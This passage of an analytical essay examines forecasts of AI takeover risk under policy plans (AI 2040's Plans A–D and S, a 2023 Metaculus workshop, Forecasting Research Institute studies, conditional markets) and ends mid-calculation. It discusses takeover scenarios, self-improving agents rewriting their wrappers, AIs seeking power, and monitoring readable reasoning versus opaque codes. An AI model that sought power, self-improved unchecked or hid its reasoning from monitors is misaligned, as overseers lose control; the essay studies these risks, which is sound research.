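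The plan letters also changed meaning between Greenblatt's 2025 post and *AI 2040*, published in 2026. In the post, Plan B was any US government effort that won one to three years for safety. In *AI 2040*, it is a campaign of sabotage with a serious risk of war. Plan C meant a lead of two to nine months in the post, but a one-month slowdown qualifies in *AI 2040*. An estimate of "the risk under Plan B" is therefore ambiguous without the source of the definition.

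### The same risks under different politics

Combining the risks in Lifland's column into a single number with the law of total probability requires odds for each plan, and the authors disagree about those. Lifland gives the race a 25% chance, Greenblatt 28%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30%, and Larsen 50%. All five consider it the most likely plan. The next table combines Lifland's takeover risks with two illustrative sets of odds, one with the race at 25% and one at 50%. The odds for the other plans all fall within the authors' ranges.

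| Plan | Risk of takeover | Odds if the race has 25% | Odds if the race has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 10% | 3% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| C+ | 55% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| D | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Any of the five | | 80% | 80% |
| Risk if one of the five happens | | 58% | 67% |

If the race has a 25% probability, multiplying each plan's risk by its probability and adding the results gives 46.6 percentage points. The five plans cover only 80% of the possibilities, so we divide by 0.8 to get 58%. The same steps give 67% if the race has a 50% probability. Both calculations use the same conditional risks, so the nine-point rise comes entirely from a more pessimistic view of politics, as does the gap between Ana and Carla.

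Nine points is close to the largest difference that the plans' odds can make here. Within the authors' ranges for each plan's odds, the lowest possible result is about 56% and the highest is about 67%. The range is narrow because four of the five plans have a risk of at least 50%, and the only much safer plan gets at most a 15% chance. By Lifland's estimates, politics could change the risk a great deal, but the authors don't expect it to.

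Both totals leave out the 20% of the probability that belongs to futures outside the five plans, so neither is a p(doom). If none of those futures ended in takeover, the overall risk would be 47% with the race at 25% and 53% with it at 50%. If all of them did, it would be 67% and 73%. The remainder includes Plan S and may include paths that weren't described. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the most obvious omission is the government taking over the AI companies, which a popular campaign could promise more easily than a treaty with China. Plan B is close to this because it merges the major American developers into one project under the president, but it also includes sabotage abroad.

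The plans can also follow one another. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be better to regulate American companies first and then extend the rules through an international agreement. A country that did this would start with something like Plan C+ and end with something like Plan A. To add up the odds across plans, a forecaster has to count that future under only one plan or give it its own row. The choice affects the total because Lifland's estimate of the risk is 55% under Plan C+ and 28% under Plan A.

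Lifland's figures in the risk column are medians across the ways each plan might be carried out, but the law of total probability requires averages. Suppose Plan A had three equally likely versions, with takeover risks of 10%, 28% and 70%. The median would be 28%, but the average would be 36%, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst version is. If badly run versions of Plan A are much more dangerous than typical ones, 28% is too low to use in the calculation.

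The estimates also assume that governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. In the story, AI would fully automate its own research in 2030 if nobody intervened, so the deal comes just in time. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for this is the end of 2028, so a president who acted in early 2029 would have about an even chance of facing a takeoff that had already begun.

### How far the authors disagree

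The authors disagree about the danger of a race much more than their single table suggests. Under Plan D, the race they expect, Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10% chance of avoiding takeover and Greenblatt gives it 55%, so their risks are 90% and 45%. Under Plan A, which they recommend, all the authors' estimates of the risk lie between 19% and 30%.

Kokotajlo gives Plan D 30% odds and a 90% risk, which adds 27 points to his total p(doom). Greenblatt gives it 28% odds and a 45% risk, which adds just under 13 points. Almost all of this 14-point gap comes from their views of how dangerous AI would be under Plan D, because they give the plan nearly the same odds.

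Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree about the level of risk under Plan C but roughly agree about how much the plan would reduce it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, 20 points below his estimate for Plan D, and Greenblatt puts it at 20%, 25 points below his. Both would therefore expect about the same number of lives to be saved if the leading company spent its lead on safety, although Kokotajlo would still expect a takeover and Greenblatt would not. Ana and Ben, by contrast, agreed about the total risk but disagreed about what a pause would achieve.

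It is harder to say who is right. Both have strong forecasting records. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025, out of 413 entries, and Kokotajlo wrote an essay in 2021 that described the AI of 2026 remarkably well. But neither record includes a takeover or a narrow escape from one, and predicting what AI systems will be able to do is a different task from predicting whether people will keep control of them.

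The spread also shows why plans should be compared using only one author's estimates. If someone replaced Lifland's 75% for Plan D with Greenblatt's 45% and kept the rest of the table, a full-speed race would appear safer than having the leading company slow down, which neither author believes. Each author's estimates depend on their own view of how hard it is to control advanced AI.

### Why Plan A went from 7% to at least 19%

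Greenblatt's 2025 post gave a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A. Nine months later, *AI 2040* reported estimates of at least 19% from all its authors, including Greenblatt. Greenblatt may have become more pessimistic about AI, or the two figures may be conditional on different things.

The 2025 version of Plan A included ten years of heavy safety investment and a slow, controlled takeoff, and its figure appears to assume that a deal delivers both. The 2026 figures cover attempts at Plan A, including those that fail. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, reports the team's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within its first ten years.

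That estimate is large enough to explain the whole difference. Suppose the risk is 7% if the deal holds and r if it doesn't, with even odds of each:

risk under an attempted Plan A = 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × r

The total is 19% if r is 31%, and 30% if r is 53%. Greenblatt's estimate for an ordinary race, 45%, falls between those values of r and gives a total of 26%. So Greenblatt could have kept the same beliefs about AI while the figure for "Plan A" almost quadrupled. Other things may also have changed, and the real futures are more varied than a deal that holds and one that collapses. But someone who saw only the two figures for "Plan A" would have no reason to suspect that the deal's fragility could account for the increase.

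A broken deal could be more or less dangerous than an uninterrupted race. Researchers would have had extra years to study safety, with better AI systems to help them, but the world would also have more chips. The team calls the computing power that accumulates during a slowdown "dry tinder". *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that the takeoff would be 25 times as fast if the deal ended in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it ended in 2040. A takeoff that would once have lasted a year would then take two weeks or less than a day, respectively. To address this, Plan A would place new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither owner could defend them and each would destroy its own rather than let the other side take them. The value of r depends heavily on whether this works.

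The authors consider cheating a smaller danger. The same co-author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at about 20%. A member of the team, replying to a comment on Mowshowitz's post, gives about 10% for a narrower event, in which a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Here too, the estimates may differ only because they refer to different events.

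*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also shows how much one person's estimate can change with the quality of a slowdown. Its author gives the following chances of a great future:

| Path | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown, enforced by simple limits on computing power | 50% |
| No slowdown (Plan D) | 20% |

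Both slowdowns last ten years, but their takeover risks differ by 45 points, and the crude slowdown is only 30 points better than none. The author thinks this is because the amount of time matters less than how people use it. In a well-run slowdown, governments let AI improve far enough to help with safety research, so that researchers study systems similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous. Developers can also accept a "safety tax", meaning a loss of efficiency in return for safety. For example, many current AI systems reason in text that people can read and check for signs of bad intentions. A system that reasoned in a private numerical code might be more efficient but harder to monitor. Under a verified deal, all the developers could agree to avoid that design and make up the difference with more chips. The author thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed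 could even increase the risk, because it would use up political will and let chips accumulate.

Most of the gap between the 95% and Lifland's 42% for a great future under Plan A could again come from what each figure is conditional on. The 50% chance that the deal breaks down and the 20% chance that a secret project overtakes it leave a 30% chance that everything goes to plan, assuming for simplicity that the two failures never happen together. If a great future is 95% likely when everything goes to plan and 20% likely in all the failed cases, as in a race, the total is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20%, or 42.5%. Two colleagues can therefore give 95% and 42% for "Plan A" without disagreeing, although the close match here is partly luck, since a failed deal might leave the world better or worse prepared than a race would.

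In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. This is lower than any of the authors' takeover risks, perhaps because a takeover that leaves people alive might not count as total catastrophe. The interview's odds for the plan, 5–20%, are higher than the supplement's 3–15%, but they are for "Plan A (or something like it)", which includes more futures.

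In the same interview, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether people will solve the problem of giving AI the right goals if they have enough time. Kokotajlo says they probably will if they carry out Plan A really well, but that, all things considered, they won't solve it in time. Either half of this answer alone would give the wrong idea of what Kokotajlo believes.

Even within *AI 2040*, the risk figures for different plans may not be comparable. Greenblatt's figure for Plan C, about 20%, probably refers to the events of a particular story, in which the leading company really does slow down. The figures for Plan A, of which the authors' lowest is 19%, probably allow for a deal that fails. Comparing them directly would suggest that Greenblatt considers a decade of international cooperation hardly better than a few months of restraint by one company. Lifland's figures for Plan C differ in the same way,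 at about 50% for the story and 60% in the comparison of plans, though that gap is small enough to be rounding.

### The shutdown plan that has no figures

AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but its comparison gives Plan S no risk figure and counts its odds under "Other". The comparison therefore has numbers for choosing between a treaty and a race, which AI 2040 considers easy, but not for the choice it considers hard, between a treaty that slows AI and one that stops it.

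*AI 2040* prefers Plan A to a shutdown because of what would happen when a deal ends. It expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse, plausibly "within a decade or so", after which the race would resume. Researchers would have learned less about controlling advanced AI than under Plan A, because they would have had no better systems to study during the shutdown. Scott Alexander, a writer who helped with *AI 2040*, supports the worry about collapse with arms control examples that Hamamoto recounts. The START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

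AI 2040 also admits an advantage of Plan S. A rule against training more capable AI is simple, whereas Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly how much further development is safe. Well-meaning officials who lack expertise could get that wrong even if the deal held.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how likely the deal is to hold. In an invented example, the risk of takeover under Plan A is 15% if the deal holds and 45% if it breaks down. Under Plan S in the same example, the risk is 5% if the deal holds, because nobody builds dangerous systems by mistake, and 60% if it breaks down, because less safety research has been done.

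| Chance that the deal breaks down | Risk under Plan A | Risk under Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 16% |
| 40% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 30% | 32.5% |
| 70% | 36% | 43.5% |

With these numbers, the plans are equal when the chance of breakdown is 40%. At the team's estimate of about 50%, Plan A is slightly better, but a modest change in any of the other figures would reverse the order. The chance of breakdown might also differ between the two plans. Two people could therefore share the team's fears about AI and choose opposite policies because one trusts treaties more. Publishing a figure for Plan S, split in this way, would let readers see which assumption they disagree with.

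Some critics think both plans would be unnecessary or useless. Mowshowitz credits one of them, Topynate, with the point that Plan A makes sense only if the technical problem is hard enough to need it but easy enough for researchers to solve before the deal unravels. If the problem is easy, Plan D would probably be safe too. If it is close to impossible, Plan A only delays the takeover. Another commenter on the post argues that millions of AI systems as clever as the best human experts would escape human control whatever the regulations. Someone with that view would estimate a very high risk under Plan A and might estimate a much lower one under Plan S, because a shutdown would keep those systems from being built.

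### Scenario scrutiny and selective optimism

The AI Futures Project presents its plan as a story because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone who favours a policy writes a detailed and plausible account of how it succeeds. The project thinks that most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer discovers that the plan is less likely to work than it seemed or has worse side effects than its supporters admitted. It thinks people rarely try the test because scrutinising their own policy reveals awkward problems, and scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of work for little reward.

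The test is a good way to make a vague condition, such as "an international slowdown", precise. A writer who has to describe 2029 month by month must decide who declares which chips, what happens to chips that nobody can find, and what either side does if the other cheats. *AI 2040* answers all of these questions. For example, companies that bought more than 10,000 top-end chips, or the equivalent, have to declare them first, and owners of hidden chips get an amnesty and cash if they come forward. The two scenarios in the 2025 Delphi study left such questions open.

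But the test cannot supply the risk figure. In the story, Plan A works, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time", which shows that success is conceivable but not how likely it is. The odds of 3–15% are for any version of Plan A. The chance of this exact version must be far smaller, because each detail, such as the data centres in Mongolia and Canada, makes it less likely.

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation but counts the effects that follow in the story as predictions. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says more bluntly that America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that is in their interest. This is close to an imposed condition, because the writers decide what one actor does and try to forecast the rest.

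Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise and improve Plan A before publication, doubts that readers can tell which of its events are goals to aim for and which are there for realism. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo's essay "Selective Optimism" describes the plan as an optimistic forecast and objects that it mixes the two. Many other readers reported the same difficulty. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which accuses Krier of misrepresenting the proposal, describes Ngo's criticism as constructive.

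Mowshowitz reports that Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the story from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz adds his own defence, that any story has to follow one path out of many and balance realism against hope, and he thinks telling no stories would be far worse.

The supplement is a fair answer to Ngo's criticism for readers who consult it, but the criticism still matters to anyone estimating the plan's probability of takeover. For example, China might not accept the deal. Two other critics in Mowshowitz's survey, Yishan and Prakash, think China would never agree to remain behind the United States. If they are right, a president who attempted Plan A would probably end up with Plan C or D, and the risk of attempting it would be much higher than 28%, though the risk given a signed deal would stay the same. Under Alexander's rule, China's decision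 is a prediction, so the risk figure should include the chance of refusal, but a reader who takes China's consent as part of the plan would leave it out.

Ngo also suggested removing the dates, so that people would discuss the details of the plan instead of the year 2040. Mowshowitz replied that people would then complain first about the missing dates. Estimating risk, at least, requires the dates, because a 2029 deal that begins a year before AI automates its own research is a different policy from the same deal signed a year after it does.

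The remaining dispute is whether the United States and China are really racing. Ngo expects other kinds of disruption to matter more. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so a plan for them has to start there. That may justify writing the story around a race, but it isn't evidence that a race is the most likely path. If Ngo is right, the 25–50% odds for Plan D may be too high, even if Lifland's estimate of how a race would end is correct.

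## The 2023 Metaculus and Future of Life Institute forecasts under AI policies

Lifland's table compares broad national strategies using risk figures from Lifland alone. Three years earlier, in 2023, a group of forecasters and AI specialists had estimated what would happen with and without single policies. They took part in AI Pathways, a two-day workshop run by the online forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter had called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. The organisers wanted to find the US policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

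About 20 people took part. Some were Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy on past questions, and the rest were specialists in AI technology or AI policy. They worked in mixed teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that most people who state a p(doom) have no training in calibration. But on average, only five or six people answered each question. The published figures are the medians of their answers, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat them as fully authoritative.

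Before the forecasting began, the organisers described four possible worlds in 2030. These differ in how fast takeoff is, whether one AI project dominates, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has decided against superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Laws and institutions keep AI from becoming much more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023.
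- In "Gatekeeper", a multinational organisation controls a single, arguably superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents anyone from building a rival.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems and people hand over more and more decisions to them. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a cautious developer keeps the first human-level AI under control, but another company secretly uses a less constrained system to start a cycle of self-improvement. Humanity is extinct by 2030.

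Metaculus published no odds for these worlds, which the organisers used to choose policies. With the specialists' help, they listed and ranked developments that would push history towards one world or another, then looked for government policies and joint company actions that could affect the top twenty or so. Most of the resulting questions were about either the odds of a policy given a development, such as an AI accident, or the odds of a development given a policy.

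### Forecasts with and without each policy

| US policy | Chance of adoption | Outcome | Without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity | 15% by 2027 | More than 10 leading developers in 2030 | 51% | 68% |
| Mandatory reports of large training runs | 15% by 2026 | Number of leading developers | | Little change |
| Chip firmware that tracks usage | 7% by 2028 | Number of leading developers | | Little change |
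| API restrictions | 7% by 2027 | AI agents that improve themselves | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and model export controls | 5% by 2027 | AI agents that improve themselves | 90% | 60% |

The last two rows concern a worry that was only weeks old. Programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had turned language models into agents by adding a "wrapper", software that gives the model a goal and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Participants feared that an agent might rewrite its own wrapper, use the improved wrapper to write a better one, and so on. The proposed restriction would stop models from calling themselves through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a language model above a stated level of power.

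Metaculus concluded that participants were most optimistic about these two policies. The figures also suggest that an API restriction would do little by itself. Participants gave it a 7% chance and gave the pair 5%, which leaves 2% for an API restriction without export controls. So in five out of seven cases where the government restricts APIs, it also controls exports, and the chance of self-improvement is 60%. For the average over all seven to be 67%, the chance in the other two must be about 85%:

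5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 85% ≈ 67%

By this calculation, the API restriction alone lowers the chance of self-improvement by about five percentage points, and the two policies together lower it by 30. These figures are imprecise because they rest on medians from a handful of people, but a campaigner who read only the API row would expect a 23-point drop from a law that might reduce the chance by far less. The condition "API restrictions" doesn't specify what else the government does, and participants evidently expected a government that passed one of these laws to pass the other. Like any forecast conditional on observing a policy, this one may therefore not measure the policy's own effect.

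The row on computing capacity could mislead in the opposite direction. It makes the policy look harmful because Metaculus published a number for the drawback, more competition, but not for the benefit, slower progress in AI capabilities. Participants reasoned that if the top companies can't pull ahead by using more chips, more of their rivals will keep up, and having more leading developers could intensify the race. But the team that discussed the policy agreed that slower progress would be its main effect and would probably outweigh any harm from the extra competition.

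That row is also hard to reconcile with another workshop forecast. Participants' median estimate was that four developers would be at the forefront when someone builds AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, with an upper quartile of seven. This implies less than a 25% chance of more than ten developers. The two questions may refer to different years and define the forefront differently, and different people may have answered them.

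### What is lost between these outcomes and catastrophe

Unlike the number of developers in 2030, a policy's effect on extinction is not something participants could estimate from what they knew of chips and companies, and no one will learn it in a few years. The effect would also have been hard to detect, because participants put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 2%. A policy that removed a quarter of that risk would lower it by half a percentage point, which is too small a difference to measure reliably with six people's estimates.

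But a forecast about self-improvement is useful to a legislator only if someone also estimates how dangerous self-improvement would be. Suppose that all of the 2% risk came from self-improving agents, and that agents that appeared despite an API restriction were as dangerous as any others. Participants' figures imply an overall chance of self-improvement of about 88%, so the restriction would lower the risk of catastrophe from about 2% to 1.5%. If only a tenth of the risk came from such agents, the reduction would be about 0.05 percentage points. Both assumptions fit the published forecasts, but the first implies ten times as many lives saved.

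The same gap makes it impossible to compare the hardware policies with the software ones. A 17-point change in the chance of having more than ten developers can't be compared with a 23-point change in the chance of self-improvement unless both are converted into a common outcome, as Lifland later did by estimating takeover risk for every plan.

### Which conditions governments have met

The United States met one of the conditions within six months, when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above a set size. Participants had given this a 15% chance of happening by 2026. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide whether a requirement counts if it has lapsed by the deadline.

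The US has not restricted total computing capacity. The day after publishing the workshop's results, Metaculus opened a public version of the question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), with a deadline at the end of 2025. The forecast fell to 0.1%, and the question resolved no. The condition's background text, which the public version reproduces, mentions that such limits might also come from concerns about cryptocurrency or the environment, so a law against energy-intensive Bitcoin mining could perhaps have met the condition without being aimed at AI.

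Metaculus also used this question as the condition for two forecasts of when AI systems would be able to develop AI software. Twelve forecasters expected this ability in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing capacity before 2026 and in April 2027 if it didn't, a delay of about 15 months. Metaculus annulled the first forecast when the condition wasn't met. The second can still be checked, but without an outcome for the first, there is no way to check the estimated delay. The workshop's 67% and 60% will also be impossible to check if their deadlines pass without the policies.

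Whether the government has adopted export controls on AI models depends on the definition. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on one model's cybersecurity abilities. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July and had still not explained them.

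A journalist could fairly call this a model export control, and for more than two weeks it cut off API access more thoroughly than anyone at the workshop had proposed. But it meets neither of the workshop's software conditions, because the department named two models from one company instead of setting a level of power, and it restricted foreigners' access rather than open release or models that call themselves. Both conditions are still unmet. Their deadline, "by 2027", is weeks away if it means the start of that year and more than a year away if it means the end.

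The directive also narrowly failed to meet another forecaster's condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The directive came two days after the survey closed, and it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

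More recent questions separate policies that the workshop treated as one. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026* covers seven possible restrictions. At one point forecasters gave a 35% chance to a rule denying access to some entities, and 1% to a rule denying it to everyone without a licence. None of the restrictions is about models calling themselves, so a "yes" would not show whether the US had adopted the restriction that the workshop considered. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on frontier AI export controls is even more specific, listing the kinds of technology that a qualifying rule must target and giving the effective dates to the minute.

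Two other policies could still be adopted before their deadlines. One is the usage-tracking firmware, which has a 2028 deadline. The other is a treaty requiring the United States and China to be open with each other about large training runs, which participants gave a 16% chance by 2030. Such a treaty would be only one component of Plan A, which *AI 2040* gives a 3–15% chance.

Participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. By the end of 2024, Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China had both released open models of roughly that standard. This weakened the case for a US ban on open release, which would have stopped only Meta. Any forecast of the ban's effect also had to include a guess about Chinese developers, whom the condition didn't mention.

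### Measuring which events matter

While Metaculus was running its workshop, the Forecasting Research Institute was developing a way to measure how strongly an intermediate event bears on the risk of catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and then named events that would greatly change that estimate. Most interviews traced a sequence of increasingly serious warning signs, with the events as branching points in a "conditional tree".

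The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all of them and spent longer on a shortlist, and 11 experts each answered part of the shortlist. For every event, respondents estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these numbers, the researchers calculated the question's value of information, meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their mind:

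value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here U is extinction, c is the event, and D measures how far a probability has moved from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A question's score is this result as a percentage of the person's total uncertainty about extinction, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = P(U). A question scores 0% if its answer would not change the person's probability of extinction, and 100% if it would make them certain whether extinction will happen.

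One superforecaster, for example, saw only a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, but said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's total risk lay in futures where the event happened. If 2030 passed without it, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%. The question's score for this person was 25%, which is very high for an event with a 1 in 200 chance of happening.

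The average score for that question across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, and this one person contributed about 3.1 percentage points of it. The superforecasters' highest average score, 6.34%, was for a question about an event in which AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it and the world's response fails to reduce the danger. So even the best question left most of their uncertainty unresolved. Still, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The experts started with a much higher average estimate of extinction risk, 16.8% against the superforecasters' 0.25%, and learned more from questions about whether AI would be misaligned.

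The closest match to the workshop's forecast about the number of leading developers was a question about an AI arms race with no dominant company or country. The question scored 0.26% with the superforecasters and 0.37% with the experts, and neither group would have changed its average estimate of extinction risk much if such an arms race happened. The workshop had therefore judged hardware policies by an outcome that both groups considered a poor predictor of extinction, though the samples were small and the questions were not identical.

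A popular question about US compute restrictions scored just 0.13% with the superforecasters. They may still have thought such restrictions useful. Governments may be more likely to restrict computing power when AI already looks dangerous, so news of a restriction could be both alarming and reassuring, leaving the superforecasters' estimate of the risk unchanged.

### Events and policies as conditions

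In McCaslin and colleagues' trees, an event could be a sign of danger without causing or preventing extinction. For example, the experts' answers imply a 24% risk of extinction if developers have to shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it was seeking power, and a 10% risk if they don't have to. Shutting down the AI presumably doesn't make anyone less safe, but having to do it would show that AI systems do seek power.

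Will Aldred, who had written up the AI Pathways workshop, questioned this result in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He agreed that a warning shot probably means AI is more dangerous, but thought it could also make governments and companies take the risk seriously, which might lower the risk overall. Participants in the workshop had expected such a reaction. They put the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. The threshold was low, since any disaster would qualify if it led a senior politician from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants thought a moderate catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030.

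An estimate conditional on a warning shot therefore combines the evidence of danger from the event with the reduction in risk that might come from the response. This is enough for someone who wants to know how worried to be after a warning. A government needs to separate the two effects because it can choose only how to respond. It needs at least two estimates for the same event, each assuming a different response. McCaslin and colleagues treat this as a separate stage of research, called "risk mitigation forecasts", in which forecasters would estimate both the cost and the benefit of each policy.

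The Forecasting Research Institute has since produced forecasts of this kind for biological weapons. In its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave the following answers.

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
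|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Legislators need the comparison between the last two rows. AI capability is the same in both, so the drop of 0.85 percentage points comes from the policies, which cancel almost 90% of the added risk. The outcome being forecast is itself a catastrophe, so no further estimate of how much it matters is needed. The policies combine measures that AI companies would take with laws on companies that sell synthetic DNA, so the 0.4% doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

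Some of the study's other conditions were events, and one had occurred by the time the institute published. The median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline of 0.3%, if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but later tests found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. A reader who had seen only the baseline would not have known that the higher forecast now applied.

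In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute returned to conditioning on events in a survey of experts about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Progress could be slow because of a treaty, a shortage of chips or a technical obstacle, and these would leave the world with different amounts of computing power and different levels of international trust, so the difference in risk doesn't measure the benefit of a slowdown policy. The condition also doesn't separate a well-run slowdown from a crude one, a distinction that *AI 2040* makes.

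### Making policy forecasts useful to governments

Staff at the institute think decision-makers often find forecasts about policies most helpful, such as forecasts of how far a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also think fitting these forecasts to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's big unsolved problems. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing policymakers the results, asking what would make them more relevant, and using the answers to write the next set of questions. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because much of the institute's work with governments and AI companies is confidential.

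The amount of work is another obstacle, since the conditional trees project needed more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions. AI forecasters could produce conditional forecasts with much less human work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports, based on conversations at the institute, that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters at this task.

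To measure progress, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what happens with and without a policy. They can therefore score both forecasts, whereas in a real-world test they would have to annul one. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to predicting governments.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using such forecasts to trigger regulation. AI forecasters with access to companies' code and research notes would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months if planned research and development continues. Because the forecasters could read the plans, business as usual would be defined much more precisely than in most estimates. But if a high forecast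 led a regulator to halt the research, the research would not continue as the forecast assumed, and no one could tell a correct warning from a false alarm.

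## Conditional prediction markets and the difference between observing a policy and imposing it

Metaculus annulled its forecast about computing limits when the United States didn't adopt them. Conditional prediction markets also cancel bets if their condition isn't met, so people can bet on what will follow a policy before they know whether anyone will adopt it.

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a catastrophe sells for 20 cents, someone who thinks the risk is 30% can buy it and expect to gain 10 cents, and someone who thinks the risk is 10% can sell. Their trades move the price towards the balance of opinion, so people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%.

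A conditional market adds a second event as a condition. For example, a trader might pay 20 cents for a contract on a catastrophe by 2045, conditional on a pause in AI development by 2030.

- If there is no pause, the market cancels the trade and returns the 20 cents.
- If there is a pause and then a catastrophe, the trader receives $1.
- If there is a pause and no catastrophe, the trader loses the 20 cents.

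The trader can win or lose only in futures with a pause, so the price estimates P(catastrophe | pause). A second market, which cancels its trades if a pause happens, estimates P(catastrophe | no pause).

The economist Robin Hanson proposed choosing policies by comparing such prices. *Policy Markets* (Hanson, 1996) used the example of war in the next US presidential term. There would be four contracts, one for each combination of Bill Clinton winning or losing the election and war occurring or not. Each would pay $1 if its combination occurred. The price of the "Clinton wins and war" contract, divided by the total price of the two contracts on a Clinton victory, estimates the chance of war if Clinton wins. The talk *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) offered the idea as a way to reinvent policy advice, which then came from academics, the media and advocates. Hanson later called the idea's use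 in government "futarchy".

### A pause that helps but looks harmful

Suppose AI is hard to control in half of all possible worlds (the dangerous ones) and easier to control in the rest (the mild ones). Traders don't know which kind of world they are in. Governments will see more evidence before they decide whether to pause, so they are much more likely to pause in a dangerous world.

| | Dangerous world | Mild world |
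|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 40% | 5% |

The pause reduces the risk in both kinds of world. Its total probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. Of those 45 points, 40 come from dangerous worlds and five from mild ones. Without a pause, 10 of the 55 points come from dangerous worlds and 45 from mild ones. The observed figures are therefore:

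P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.40 × 40% + 0.05 × 5%) / 0.45 ≈ 36%

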